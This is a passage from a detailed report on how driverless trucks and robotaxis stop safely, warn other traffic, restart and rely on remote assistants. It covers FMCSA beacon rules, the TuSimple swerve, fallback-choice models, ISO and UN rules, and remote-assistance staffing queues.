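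A robotaxi in a city can usually turn into a side street within a minute or so. A truck ten miles from the next exit needs more than nine minutes to reach it at 65 mph, and then it has to find somewhere big enough to park. (The next section weighs the danger of stopping in a live lane against that of driving on.)

Help may also be far away. Aurora's routes have spread to Fort Worth and El Paso, which are roughly 600 miles apart. If its crews were based only in those two cities, a truck stopped halfway between them would wait more than four hours. One such wait would make up nearly half of Aurora's ten hours, so either long waits were rare that autumn or the company had people closer to the trucks.

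At a breakdown, a human driver can look at a smoking wheel, tell a police officer what is in the trailer, or move the truck a few yards when asked. FreightWaves' *Nobody is asking the hard questions* raises the question of what a state trooper should do after finding a driverless truck broken down at night. The waiver banned hazardous loads, which avoided the worst version of this problem.

Growth alone would not create a crisis if stops stayed as rare as in Aurora's figures. Aurora expects to have 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026 and has spoken of 30,000 by 2030, according to Land Line's *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production*. At that rate per truck, a fleet of 30,000 would have about four trucks stranded at any moment, spread across the country.

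That calculation leaves out common-cause failures, in which a single cause stops many trucks at once, as bad weather could. When Paccar's request became public in 2025, an Aurora spokesperson told Heavy Duty Trucking that a truck might end its trip and pull over because of rain, since the company had not yet validated its system for driving in rain. If a storm crossed a busy route, every Aurora truck there would pull over within the same hour. Aurora can hold trucks back when the forecast is bad, and extending the operational design domain to cover rain removes rain as a cause, but any other weather that the system can't handle could have the same effect.

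### How Aurora's trucks are meant to reach the shoulder

Aurora designed its trucks to decide for themselves whether to stop. The spokesperson said that observers have no part in that decision and do not take over while the truck is driving itself. Their job is to watch and to help with a "timely recovery" once the truck has pulled over.

Aurora's *Detecting and responding to a sideswipe* describes a real collision in which another vehicle veered towards one of the company's trucks at over 65 mph. The driving system detected the vehicle and planned to move away onto the shoulder, but the vehicle hit the left side of the trailer. The system recognised the collision immediately, and the human operator then took control, slowed down and pulled over. Aurora says that a truck with no operator will slow down and pull over by itself while a specialist in the company's command centre calls the emergency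 services.

This is good evidence that the system noticed the danger, but weaker evidence about the pull-over, because a person drove from that point. Cruise's October 2023 collision also showed that pulling over after an impact is safe only if the system knows what it has hit. A truck's trailer is long, so something could be caught in it far behind the cab.

The steering, brakes and driving system evidently still worked after the sideswipe. Reaching the shoulder would be harder if one of them failed. A truck has to steer, brake, keep its computers powered and sense where the shoulder is, so it needs an independent backup for each of these functions. The 2025 waiver requires redundant power sources for the beacons but does not require redundancy in the systems that get the truck off the road.

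### Triangles and beacons

Most of the public argument about stopped trucks has been about how they warn other drivers. Under the federal rule, a truck driver who stops on a highway or its shoulder for any reason other than normal traffic must switch on the hazard lights and, within ten minutes, set out three reflective triangles or at least six flares. In the basic layout, one triangle goes about 10 feet from the truck on the side facing traffic, one about 100 feet behind it and one about 100 feet ahead. If the truck is within 500 feet of a bend or the crest of a hill, a triangle goes 100 to 500 feet away in that direction.

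A driverless truck has nobody to set out warning devices when it stops on a highway. Reason's *House Transportation Bill Eliminates Obscure Rule That Effectively Bans Driverless Trucks* (2026) calls the rule requiring them a de facto ban. In 2023 Aurora and Waymo, which then had a trucking division, asked FMCSA to accept amber beacons mounted high on the cab instead.

FMCSA refused the exemption in December 2024 (*Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation; Application for an Exemption*, 2024). It called beacons promising but objected to how loosely the companies had defined them. The companies had asked for permission to use "any configuration of similar effectiveness", and for the exemption to cover every company with driverless trucks, anywhere in the country. FMCSA also wanted better monitoring. It left open the possibility of a request that defined the beacons better and was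 limited to named companies and particular places.

Aurora sued the following month. Schremmer (2025), in *Aurora outlines arguments for lawsuit against FMCSA*, reported Aurora's claim that FMCSA had insisted on an industry-wide application and then rejected it for being too broad. Aurora also argued that the agency had no research showing that warning triangles improve safety. FMCSA announced a study of warning devices only after it rejected the application.

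FMCSA and Aurora settled in October 2025. The agency granted a waiver for three months at a time, and Aurora agreed to drop the case. The terms included the details that the agency had found missing. They required at least one rear-facing beacon on each side of the cab and one facing forward, all at least 100 inches above the ground. They also specified the beacons' brightness and required them to flash at a different rate from the hazard lights.

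On 7 October 2026, a five-year exemption replaced the waiver. It is open to any company with Level 4 trucks that notifies FMCSA and meets the conditions. The beacons must now come on within five minutes instead of ten, while the ordinary hazard lights keep flashing, according to The Trucker's *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles* (2026). Companies must report within five days any crash that happens while the beacons are on or should be on, and must file annual reports. Aurora and Waymo had pointed out in 2023 that a computer can switch the beacons on at once, so five minutes is a generous limit.

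The BUILD America 250 Act, a House bill from May 2026, would go further by writing beacons into law and stopping FMCSA from banning them later.

### The evidence for beacons

Aurora relied mainly on two studies from 2022. In the first, which Waymo paid for, the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute had 48 people drive round a closed track, half by day and half by night, and pass a truck stopped on the shoulder, in the lane ahead, and on the shoulder after a curve. The participants preferred the beacons to triangles as a sign that a truck had stopped. Their preference is weak evidence that beacons lead to safer driving, and people in an experiment are probably more alert than someone in the third hour of a night drive.

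Aurora ran the second study on Interstate 45, where sensors on a truck parked on the right shoulder recorded more than 7,000 passing vehicles. The drivers didn't know they were in a study. Aurora reported that the proportion of drivers who reacted, the distance at which they reacted, and the proportion who moved over to leave more room were similar for beacons and triangles. This study was much closer to the real situation than the first, but it covered only one stretch of Texas highway, and neither study's report describes the weather.

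By 2026 FMCSA was more positive about the beacons. It found that drivers who saw them started braking or changing lanes further from the truck, and at night also passed more slowly, according to Infobae's *Estados Unidos autorizó a los camiones sin conductor a prescindir de los* (2026). Aurora had claimed only similar responses, so the agency may have had more data or read the results differently.

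Aurora also pointed to its record under the waiver, with no beacon faults and no collisions while its trucks were stopped. Ten hours of stopped time is far too little to prove much. By a common statistical rule of thumb, seeing no events in a period rules out, with 95 percent confidence, only an average of more than three events per period of that length. Aurora's record therefore rules out only a crash rate above about one every three hours and twenty minutes of stopped time, which is far higher than anyone suggested. The annual reports will be more useful, if the public can see them.

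### The critics

The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), which represents truckers who run their own trucks, opposed the request from the start. Land Line's *OOIDA pokes holes in driverless truck exemption request* (2026) reports its objection that the studies did not cover the range of weather, roads, lighting and traffic that trucks meet. OOIDA's strongest point is that on bends and hills, a driver can walk back and put a triangle where approaching traffic will see it before the truck comes into view, but a beacon is fixed to the truck.

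Michael Eaton, a trucker, made the related point that triangles matter for how far ahead they warn drivers, as well as for being visible. At 65 mph a car covers about 95 feet a second, so every 100 feet between the triangle and the truck gives a driver about one more second of warning. On a blind bend, that may be all the warning there is. Aurora and Waymo had replied in 2023 that their studies included stops after curves and, in Aurora's case, beyond the crest of a hill. Those tests help, but drivers still can't see a light when a hill blocks their view of it.

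OOIDA also asked what happens when the beacons fail. A triangle needs no electricity, while an electrical fault or fire that stops a truck might also disable its beacons. Redundant power helps if one supply fails, but not if the cab is burning or the truck is lying on its side. FMCSA answered that triangles also fall over, and that drivers put them in the wrong place or are too badly hurt to put them out. Land Line's *FMCSA exemption gives driverless trucks a green light* (2026) quotes the agency as having "no data suggesting" that beacons fail more often, but the quoted passage also offers no data that they fail less often.

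The Truck Safety Coalition, a road-safety group, attacked the decision more broadly, telling FMCSA that an exemption would be "regulatory malpractice" and that no technology so revolutionary had ever received such a "hall pass" on so little information. The complaint about information is fair, given how little the companies publish about their stops. But FMCSA has the better case for using beacons instead of triangles on a straight road, because beacons can start within seconds and nobody has to walk along a highway at night to set them up. The evidence is thinner for bends and hills, though a company could reduce the problem by programming its trucks to avoid stopping there where possible.

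Kostas Giannoulias, a van driver, challenged the earlier waivers in a federal appeals court in September 2026. He said he hauled freight on roads in Texas and Oklahoma where Aurora's trucks run, and that the beacons put him at risk. FMCSA called this speculative, and on 5 October the court declined to suspend the waiver. The same day he asked it to reconsider, claiming to have internal Aurora messages, procedures and videos from a current employee. Aurora asked the court to seal the material as proprietary, and the allegations remain untested.

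### The TuSimple swerve of April 2022

The best-known failure of an automated truck happened on 6 April 2022 on Interstate 10 in Tucson, Arizona. The truck was run by TuSimple, then a developer of self-driving trucks, and had a safety driver and a test engineer in the cab. When they engaged the driving system, the truck turned sharply left across a lane and hit a concrete barrier while the driver tried to steer back, according to FreightWaves' *Feds close probe into TuSimple autonomous truck crash*. Nobody was hurt.

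The AI Incident Database reproduces The Wall Street Journal's account of an internal company report on the cause. According to the report, someone in the cab had not properly rebooted the system before engaging it, so it carried out a left-turn command from two and a half minutes earlier, which the software should have erased. At 65 mph, a truck covers nearly three miles in that time, so the command was meant for a different stretch of road.

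TuSimple blamed "human error" by two operators who had skipped steps, CDLLife reported. According to Heavy Duty Trucking, the company told NHTSA that the driving system "was not functional at that moment" because its computer unit had not been initialised, and that nobody should have tried to activate it. Both statements may be accurate, but they don't excuse the design, which should have prevented a system that wasn't ready to drive from engaging, let alone turning the steering wheel.

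The company grounded its fleet and added automated checks to prevent a repeat, which suggests software could have caught the mistake. TuSimple (2023) later announced that FMCSA had closed its investigation without penalties and that NHTSA had not opened one. Neither agency appears to have published a finding on the cause, so the explanation comes from the company's own documents.

When a driverless truck restarts on a shoulder, there is no person on board who might skip a step in the restart, but also no one who could take the wheel if the truck steered the wrong way. Before the truck moves, its software has to discard every command from before the stop and work out again where the truck is.

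## How a vehicle should stop and start again

Stopping is the least risky choice only if the stop is short or the alternatives are worse. A vehicle has to decide whether to stop before anyone knows how long the stop will last.

### The options and what they need

A vehicle in trouble can usually do something between driving on as normal and stopping where it is. The table lists five options in roughly the order a careful driver would consider them.

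| Option | Sensors | Map | Power and computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on slowly | A reliable view all round, though at shorter range than usual | The route and the road rules | The whole driving system, for as long as the problem lasts |
| Clear the junction | A view ahead and of crossing traffic | Where the junction ends | Motor, steering and planning for a few seconds |
| Pull over | A view to the side and behind, and of the kerb or shoulder | Where stopping is allowed | The same, for up to a minute or so |
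| Reach a refuge, such as an exit or car park | Nearly everything that normal driving needs | Where the refuges are and how to get there | The same, for several minutes |
| Stop in lane | A view ahead and of the lane markings | Little or nothing | Brakes, steering and a basic backup computer for a few seconds |

A vehicle can stop in its lane after almost any fault because doing so requires few working systems. The simplest version, which ISO calls a straight stop, involves little more than braking, so on a bend the vehicle can end up across the lane line. Whether the other options are available depends on what has failed. A car that has lost only its data link is still physically capable of all five options, while a car with no working forward sensors can safely do very little.

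Driving on and pulling over are each sometimes the wrong choice. The Waymo car that met floodwater in San Antonio carried on slowly when it should have stopped. Tandon and colleagues list a case in Austin where several robotaxis pulled over as a precaution in severe weather but partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp, and police had to deal with them. Kröger and Brettin also warn that a road shoulder may not have room for several vehicles from one fleet.

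### When moving on beats standing still

Moving to a better place adds risk only during the manoeuvre, which usually takes seconds, while the risk of standing still builds up every minute, and faster where traffic passes at speed. Each extra minute also delays more people.

A simple comparison needs five quantities. Let *p* be the chance that moving causes an injury crash, and *s* the chance, in each minute of standing, that someone is hurt in a crash with the stopped vehicle. *T* is the length of the stop in minutes, and *q* is the number of people who arrive each minute and can't get past. Finally, *w* is the number of person-minutes of delay that count as being as bad as one injury crash. Moving is the better choice when:

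*p* < *sT* + *qT*² / 2*w*

The delay term grows with the square of the stop's length because a longer stop holds up more people and makes each of them wait longer. If ten people arrive every minute, a two-minute stop causes 20 person-minutes of delay and a 20-minute stop causes 2,000.

No operator appears to have published values for these quantities, so all the numbers in the following two examples are assumptions.

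In this example, a robotaxi has stopped in a city junction, ten seconds' drive from a free kerb. The chance that moving there causes an injury crash is 50 in a million if the car's sensors work and 2,000 in a million if they are damaged. Traffic is slow, so staying put adds a risk of only one in a million per minute, but ten people a minute get stuck behind the car. We count one injury crash as equal to a million person-minutes of delay, or about $330,000 at $20 an hour.

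A robotaxi has stopped in a middle lane of a ring road, with traffic passing at 50 mph. Each minute it stays there, the chance of an injury crash is 500 in a million. If it drives to the next exit, the chance is 100 in a million if it has lost only its connection, and 10,000 in a million if it has lost its forward sensors. This comparison leaves out delay because other traffic can pass on both sides.

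| Case | Harm of moving | Harm of standing 1 minute | Harm of standing 20 minutes | Moving becomes better after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City street, sensors working | 50 | 6 | 2,020 | 3 minutes |
| City street, sensors damaged | 2,000 | 6 | 2,020 | 20 minutes |
| Ring road, connection lost | 100 | 500 | 10,000 | 12 seconds |
| Ring road, forward sensors lost | 10,000 | 500 | 10,000 | 20 minutes |

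*Harm is in injury crashes, or the equivalent in delay, per million stops. All figures follow from the assumed numbers.*

In the city, nearly all the harm of a long stop comes from delay, so how long a car should wait before moving depends on how much weight delay is given. A car with working sensors should wait about three minutes, but if delay counted for a tenth as much, it should wait about nine. It should move much sooner if there is an ambulance in the queue.

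On the ring road, the collision risk determines how long a stopped car should wait for help before leaving. The assumed rate is high, at about three injury crashes for every 100 cars stopped for an hour each. Police reported no injuries in Wuhan, so the true rate may be lower. At a tenth of the assumed rate, a car that had lost only its connection should still leave within two minutes, but one without forward sensors should wait more than three hours for help.

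*T* is the hardest quantity for the car to estimate, because the wait depends on how busy the control room is and how far away the nearest crew is. The operator knows both and could send each car an expected waiting time. A car that has lost its connection should assume a long wait. During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, staying stopped until a person answered was a reasonable rule while answers came promptly, but a bad one once requests built up. A time limit would have helped any car that had stopped inside a junction and could detect a clear way out.

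Earlier research that Kröger and Brettin cite uses similar criteria for whether a stopped state is acceptable: how often vehicles end up in one, how risky the position is and how quickly someone resolves it. An operator can therefore make the same stopping place more acceptable by sending help faster.

### What ISO and the United Nations require

Under ISO's 2024 standard, a minimal risk manoeuvre has to aim for the safest achievable stop, which is often not the quickest. The vehicle should avoid sudden hard braking and keep looking for ways to reduce the risk as it slows. It may break traffic rules to do so, for example by stopping in a lane. Once the manoeuvre has begun, the driving system can't return to normal driving automatically.

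The standard does not cover how a vehicle decides to begin a manoeuvre. According to its scope note, many events can trigger one, and the industry has no general agreement on how to classify them. It also applies only to light-duty vehicles, so it excludes the heavy trucks that have the most difficulty stopping safely.

A more important gap for robotaxis is that ISO counts a temporary stop within the operational design domain as ordinary driving. A robotaxi waiting for an answer at a dark traffic light may therefore not have started a minimal risk manoeuvre. In that case, the requirements for where to stop would not apply to it, even if it blocked the junction for half an hour.

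*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), a paper on remotely driven vehicles, argues for a narrower definition, under which a manoeuvre should not be called "minimal risk" if the vehicle performs it without analysing its surroundings. Such a manoeuvre might end in a minimal risk condition, but so might any other. By this definition, a car that brakes blindly whenever its data link drops is not performing a minimal risk manoeuvre.

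A UN forum approved the first global rules for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026, in two votes under separate treaties, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Countries in the 1958 treaty accept one another's approvals. The United Nations (2026) gave them six months from 30 July to object, and the regulation will take effect unless more than a fifth do. The United States and China voted under the 1998 treaty. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country in that treaty then starts its own process for adopting the rules, and can decline if it gives its reasons in writing.

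The rules use the term "mitigated risk condition" for the stopped state. They specify when a vehicle must reach this state, but not how or where it should stop. Under a proposed guidance text, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, the vehicle should be fully stopped with its parking brake on. The text's examples of acceptable end states range from stopping in the lane to leaving the highway or driving to the nearest parking spot. A manufacturer could therefore choose the crudest option, stopping in the lane, and still be within the examples.

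SAE International tried to tighten this in April with *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), which proposes that a system leaving its operational design domain must aim to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules, whether or not someone aboard could take over. But SAE's companion paper, *ADS* (2026), points out that the regulation does not define an unsafe stopping location. Without a definition, an inspector has little basis for failing a car that stops in a junction.

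A provision forbidding unreasonable disruption of traffic could also help. Guidance the British government proposed in April clarifies that this allows ordinary interactions, such as joining from a ramp or waiting to turn, even if other drivers have to adjust their speed (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). It is harder to decide how long a stationary car may block a lane before the disruption becomes unreasonable.

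The other provision requires a strategy for detecting and responding to instructions from police and similar officials. The proposed guidance gives "move out of way" as one example of an instruction. The driving system does not have to obey by itself, since the manufacturer may rely on remote intervention or let the official drive the vehicle. Letting an official move the vehicle, as an officer did in Austin on 1 March, could therefore count as an acceptable strategy, although it took that officer away from responding to a mass shooting.

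The guidance was still a draft in the spring, and UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) scheduled a revised version for September. According to GlobalAutoRegs, drafts of the next amendments to the rules are due by January 2028, with final proposals a year later.

### Letting people direct a stopped car

*When Stopping Fails* proposes that a driverless car should be able to take directions from the people around it, so that it has an alternative to standing still when it is unsure. Tandon and colleagues surveyed incidents and research but did not run an experiment or build a system.

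The paper sorts 11 incidents by whether the weakness lay in perceiving the scene, planning a response or controlling the vehicle. Five come from a single hearing in the California legislature, and one involves a food delivery robot. The sample is small by the paper's own account, and it can't show how common each weakness is. But many of the cars had somebody nearby who knew what the car should do.

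In one test that the proposal cites, a neural network recognised traffic controllers' gestures almost 97 percent of the time, taking about 0.6 seconds. The test used a limited set of standard gestures under controlled conditions. Even so, an error rate of about one in 33 would be high at a junction where an officer directs hundreds of cars. It is also unclear how well such systems would work in smoke or bad weather, or when an officer is half hidden behind a van.

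Other researchers have trained models to connect an instruction such as "pull over at the curb" to objects in the scene and to plan a path. Most of these models assume that the instruction is clear and valid. Tandon and colleagues want the car to estimate how likely it is to have read a gesture correctly and how likely the person is to have the authority to give it. The planning software would use both estimates to decide whether to override its normal behaviour. The car would also check that a spoken instruction was possible, legal and safe before following it.

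Letting people on the street direct a car would have helped the firefighters who waved at a line of Waymo cars in Austin and the workers who tried to stop a car at the Denver market. It would not have helped the passengers in Wuhan, because nobody could safely walk up to their cars to direct them. It could also give pranksters another way to move a car. Checking that a person has authority to direct the car would reduce that risk, but a strict check might reject a firefighter whose coat covers their uniform.

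### The case for a plain stop

The main advantage of a plain stop is that engineers can verify it. A tester can trigger a fault on a track and measure whether the car slows steadily, keeps to its lane and stays put. For a pull-over, the tester also has to vary the traffic in the next lane, the cyclists on the inside and the condition of the kerb. With five fallback options and ten kinds of fault, there are 50 combinations to check, even without varying the road or the weather. The software also has to choose among the options when part of it may be broken.

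The strongest evidence for keeping the response simple is the October 2023 incident in which a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian while pulling over. In the comparison above, the software acted as if *p* was tiny when an injury was close to certain. The car should have stayed still until somebody had looked underneath it, however long the delay.

The argument for a plain stop is convincing when a vehicle has hit something or can't trust its sensors, but much weaker when a robotaxi is waiting for an answer or has lost only its connection. Although pulling over to a kerb is formally an extra option, a robotaxi does it at every drop-off, so its engineers should already have tested it thoroughly. Most of what went wrong in San Francisco and Wuhan was how long the cars stood and who was behind them, and a track test of a plain stop doesn't cover either.

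### After the vehicle has stopped

Most research on the subject covers only what happens until the vehicle comes to rest. Kröger and Brettin analyse how it can then leave the stopped state. They held two brainstorming sessions with up to eight knowledgeable participants and had no experiment or accident data. They worked through five of the reasons for stopping, including a failed power supply and a lost data link.

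Each reason has its own scenario tree, which starts with the cause and branches at yes-or-no questions until every branch reaches an end state. The branches carry no probabilities, so the trees can reveal dangerous sequences but not how likely they are.

In most of the scenarios the car reached a minimal risk condition safely. In some it would have kept driving while breaking traffic rules or exceeding its own design limits, which led Kröger and Brettin to ask whether someone outside the car should monitor it continuously. Many branches ended with the car returning to the road temporarily, sometimes with a partly defective driving system, because staying where it was would have been worse.

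They treat a stop in a highway lane as the most urgent case. The operator should try to get the car back into traffic or onto the shoulder, but moving it can make matters worse. The operator's connection may drop halfway, the fault may make the car swerve into a faster lane, or other drivers may have got used to steering round the stationary car and be confused when it moves.

Whether to restart is less obvious when a car has stopped on a highway shoulder. Suppose it pulled over because of heavy rain and the rain then stops. The car is working properly and back inside its operational design domain, but it still has to join highway-speed traffic from a standstill. The operator may reasonably leave it where it is, though not indefinitely, because the shoulder may not stay safe if traffic changes. Rejoining traffic is less risky on city streets, where the difference in speed is smaller and drivers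 are used to stopped cars.

Their most far-reaching suggestion is that a road should be outside the operational design domain if a fallback there would end in an unacceptable position, even if the system can drive there perfectly well. Applied strictly, this would keep robotaxis off any elevated expressway where they might have to stop in a middle lane. That is a severe restriction to impose for a rare event, but an operator could loosen it by showing that its cars can reach an exit after all but the worst faults.

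### Who decides that it can move again

ISO requires a person to be involved in every restart, while the European Union also accepts a self-check. In Germany, according to Kröger and Brettin, the stopped car proposes one or more manoeuvres, and the operator checks and approves one. The operator can also suggest a different manoeuvre, which the car carries out if its driving system accepts it. In Switzerland, if the driving system can't move the car, a driver at the scene has to move it.

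A remote operator who must approve a restart usually sees the scene through the stopped car's own sensors, so this approval may not be much safer than a self-check by the car. If a camera has failed or a person is lying in a blind spot, the operator may miss the danger for the same reason the car did. Passengers, police or a roadside crew can provide independent evidence, and an operator should have some before allowing the car to move after a collision.

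The operator also needs to know that the cause of the stop has gone, that the car has located itself correctly and that its planned path is clear now. An approval is dangerous if the scene has changed since the operator gave it. A pedestrian walking at normal speed covers about 14 metres in ten seconds, enough to cross most streets. An approval should therefore expire within seconds, and the car should check the path again as it starts to move.

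People nearby also need some warning before a stopped vehicle moves. Tandon and colleagues mention a driverless car that San Francisco police pulled over in 2022 because its headlights were off. When the officer walked away, the car moved forward briefly and then stopped again with its hazard lights on. There may have been a good reason for this, but the officer had no way of knowing that the car was about to move.

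Software should discard old commands before a restart, as the TuSimple swerve showed, but it should keep earlier detections of hazards. If the sensors last detected a pedestrian near the front bumper, the software should treat her as still there until the sensors have covered that space again. If no sensor can cover that space, a person has to go and check it.

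## Remote assistance: staffing, authority and the data link

A remote assistant can get a stopped car moving again only if they are free, have permission to do what the car needs, and have a working connection to it. In February 2026 Edward Markey, a US senator, asked seven American companies how they arrange this. Aurora (2026) and Waymo replied on 17 February, and May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla and Zoox in March. Markey did not write to Baidu, so there are no comparable answers about Apollo Go.

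### A session from question to release

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a car that comes to roadworks where the cones stand in an unusual pattern. The car sends a question, such as which lane the cones are meant to close, and Waymo's system passes it to an available agent trained for that kind of request. The agent sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D model of what the car has detected, and can rewind the video to see how the scene developed.

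The agent can mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, propose a path. The car checks the advice against its sensor data and can reject it or wait before acting on it. In one Waymo video, a car is on a blocked, narrow street, and an agent makes room for a truck by proposing a path towards a private driveway, which Waymo's cars normally avoid. The car waits because a cyclist is about to enter the path, and moves once the way is clear. The agent then suggests a path back onto the road.

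When the car proceeds, the agent returns to a common pool and takes the next request from any car in the fleet. Some requests are trivial, such as checking whether a car is empty or clean. Waymo told Markey that the average time from request to advice, including the agent's thinking time, is "a matter of seconds". It also said the car resolves most questions by itself before an agent replies. If the car still can't continue, a roadside crew fetches it.

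Even a smooth session with police can occupy an agent for many times as long as a question about cones. Waymo's most experienced agents, the Event Response Team, handle these sessions, along with collisions and towing. When a Waymo car blocked the ambulance in Austin in March, the officer took about 30 seconds to get in and nearly another minute, while talking to Waymo, to switch off the driving system. Axios reported that, by Waymo's account, the whole episode lasted under three minutes.

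### What agents may do

The companies gave their staff different powers. The table combines the companies' letters with the delay figures from *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

| Company | Where agents work | What they may do | One-way delay in the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | Answer questions and suggest paths; a US team can prompt a stopped car forward at 2 mph | 150 milliseconds from the US, 250 from abroad (medians) |
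| Tesla | Austin and Palo Alto | Give advice, change the path or destination, nudge the car, reboot its systems, drive it at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |
| Zoox | Several US centres | Assess the scene and suggest paths | 333 milliseconds at worst |
| Motional | Las Vegas | Approve the car's plan or suggest another | 300 milliseconds from the car, 80 to it |
| May Mobility | Ann Arbor, Michigan | Approve or suggest manoeuvres | 100–140 milliseconds, 500 at worst |
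| Nuro | United States | Give limited guidance | 200 milliseconds |
| Aurora | Coppell, Texas, and Pittsburgh | Give information and advice | Not disclosed |

Tesla's remote staff have by far the most authority. According to Tesla, they can change a car's destination, but in August a support agent could not reroute Reggie Overton's Tesla. Either Overton had reached a different team, or the tool does less than Tesla's description suggests.

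All seven companies assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. His office doubts this because a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after a remote agent gave the car incorrect information. The federal National Transportation Safety Board investigated the case.

A car can reject a remote assistant's proposed path if it detects a cyclist in the way. It has much less basis for rejecting a wrong answer about something it could not interpret confidently itself. The car's check therefore protects better against collisions with detected objects than against mistakes about what a sign, a signal or a line of cones means.

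### How often the cars ask

None of the seven companies would disclose how often its vehicles ask for help. Waymo called the figure a trade secret that would reveal its engineering progress to competitors. It also said that requests per mile had fallen over time, and that the raw number was misleading because many requests need no answer. May Mobility argued that the numbers would not be comparable because companies count requests differently. Companies could address that by agreeing on a definition, so it is a poor reason to withhold the figures.

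Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022, and that this share has since fallen to about 6 percent. The software has evidently improved at driving around them, but the shares don't show whether the total number of requests fell.

Waymo published its staffing figures in a blog post, *Advice, not control* (2026), on the day it answered Markey. About 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. In its letter, Waymo said it would keep its ratio of operators to vehicles confidential, but these figures give about 43 cars per agent. The working ratio differs because some cars are always parked or charging and not every agent can take every request.

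The 70 agents covered more than 400,000 rides a week, or about 34 rides for each hour an agent was on duty. At that rate, cars could be asking for help once in several rides or several times per ride, depending on how long each answer takes and how much time agents spend idle.

### A queue with assumed numbers

All the numbers in this example are assumptions. A city has 1,000 robotaxis on the road. During a power cut, each moving car sends a help request once every ten minutes on average, then stops until an agent has answered. Each request takes an agent one minute to answer.

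With 70 agents, the operator can answer 70 requests a minute. Once the queue has settled, requests arrive at the same rate as agents answer them. Each moving car sends one request every ten minutes, so 700 cars must be moving to produce 70 requests a minute. Agents are helping another 70 cars, and the remaining 230 wait about 3.3 minutes each (230 ÷ 70).

Suppose only 20 agents are available because the others are serving other cities or lack the right training. Then 200 cars keep moving, agents answer 20, and 780 wait about 39 minutes each (780 ÷ 20).

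With *N* cars, *c* agents, *a* minutes per answer and *T* minutes of driving between requests, the wait in minutes is:

*aN*/*c* − *a* − *T*

If the result is zero or less, there is no lasting queue, though a few requests may still arrive together and wait briefly. In this power cut, a lasting queue forms once there are more than 11 cars per agent, so the operator would need about 91 agents to avoid one.

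On an ordinary day, each of the same cars might request help once every two hours. Only about eight agents would be busy at a time, so a team of 20 would be idle more than half the time and answer nearly every request immediately. That team would leave more than three-quarters of the fleet waiting during the power cut, but a manager looking at monthly averages could reasonably conclude that the city had too many agents.

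The queue also builds quickly. If all 1,000 cars were moving when the power failed, about half would be stopped ten minutes later. Even after the cause of the requests disappears, 20 agents would need 40 minutes to release the 800 stopped cars.

Real fleets would differ from this model in both directions. Some cars would resolve the problem without an operator and leave the queue early, if their software allowed it. Others would get stuck behind waiting cars without having sent a request. Waymo has not published enough about its December backlog in San Francisco to show how closely the backlog matched the model.

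### Testing the remedies

The next table starts from the case with 20 agents and changes one thing at a time.

| Change | Cars moving | Cars waiting | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 780 | 39 minutes |
| Cars ask half as often | 400 | 580 | 29 minutes |
| Answers take half as long | 400 | 580 | 14.5 minutes |
| Ten more agents | 300 | 670 | 22 minutes |
| Half the cars leave the road | 200 | 280 | 14 minutes |
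| Cars blocking junctions go first (one request in ten) | 200 | 780 | Almost none for those cars, 43 minutes for the rest |
| Each answer releases five cars | About 910 | Almost none | Almost none |

Halving the number of requests would end the queue if there were 70 agents, but with 20 it would still leave most of the fleet stopped. Ending the queue with 20 agents would require about 80 percent fewer requests. Waymo's main repair after December was to mark areas as blacked out, which could reduce requests by that much at dark traffic lights but not in a crowd.

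With faster answers, each car waits half as long but twice as often as it would with fewer requests, so the same number of cars stand still in both cases. Waymo already measures its agents on handling time as well as correctness. Pressing them to go faster in a crisis would risk more mistakes like the one at the school bus, and nobody would have time to review them.

Sharing answers works best in this model, but it suits only questions with the same answer for every car. An agent who confirms that the lights at a junction are dead could release every car that has asked about them. The agent can't confirm for all of them that the crossing is clear, because a pedestrian may step out between the second car and the third, so each car would still have to find its own gap. A wrong answer would also mislead five cars instead of one, so shared answers should expire quickly and agents should be able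 to withdraw them.

Giving priority to cars in junctions shortens their wait by about 39 minutes and lengthens the wait for the others by about four, without increasing the number of cars released. This is well worth doing if a car in a junction is blocking an ambulance. The software has to identify which cars are doing harm, and cars that stop at dark signals may nearly all be in or near junctions. The ranking would then need finer distinctions, such as whether a bus is stuck behind the car or whether the car is at the front of a line of other robotaxis.

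The first few extra agents shorten the wait the most. But with half the fleet stopped after ten minutes, extra agents who have to travel to work will arrive too late to prevent the jam. Agents at other centres can help sooner if they have the right training. Waymo told Markey that its system automatically moves work to another centre if one fails. In a surge, however, agents at every centre may already be busy.

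Suspending service helps only if the cars can leave the road without requesting help many more times. If driving to the depot takes 20 minutes, each car requests help twice on the way, and 20 agents need at least 100 minutes to answer all 2,000 requests. If each car instead parks at a kerb two minutes away, the fleet sends about 200 requests, which the agents can answer in ten minutes. A partial suspension also works, since 20 agents can support 220 cars in these conditions without a lasting queue.

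Zoox said it tracks how busy its agents are and, when necessary, makes fewer robotaxis available, calls in more staff or transfers sessions to another centre. Tying the number of cars to the number of free agents is sensible, provided the company reacts within minutes. Zoox did not say how busy agents must be before it acts, or whether it has tried this approach in a citywide emergency.

An operator could simulate a surge in requests for help to find out whether its remote staff can handle one. Two months before the San Francisco power cut, Matthew Wansley, a professor at the Cardozo School of Law, and his co-authors proposed that regulators require robotaxi companies to take part in such exercises, Smart Cities Dive reported. An independent audit of Waymo's remote assistance in 2025 examined training and daily operations and confirmed that the agents were not driving. Waymo's description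 of the audit does not mention a test with hundreds of cars requesting help at once.

### Slow links

Delays in the data link are tiny compared with these queues. A message takes about a tenth of a second longer to travel between a Waymo car and the Philippines than between the car and an American centre, which makes no practical difference when the car is stationary and waiting for someone to confirm whether a traffic light is out.

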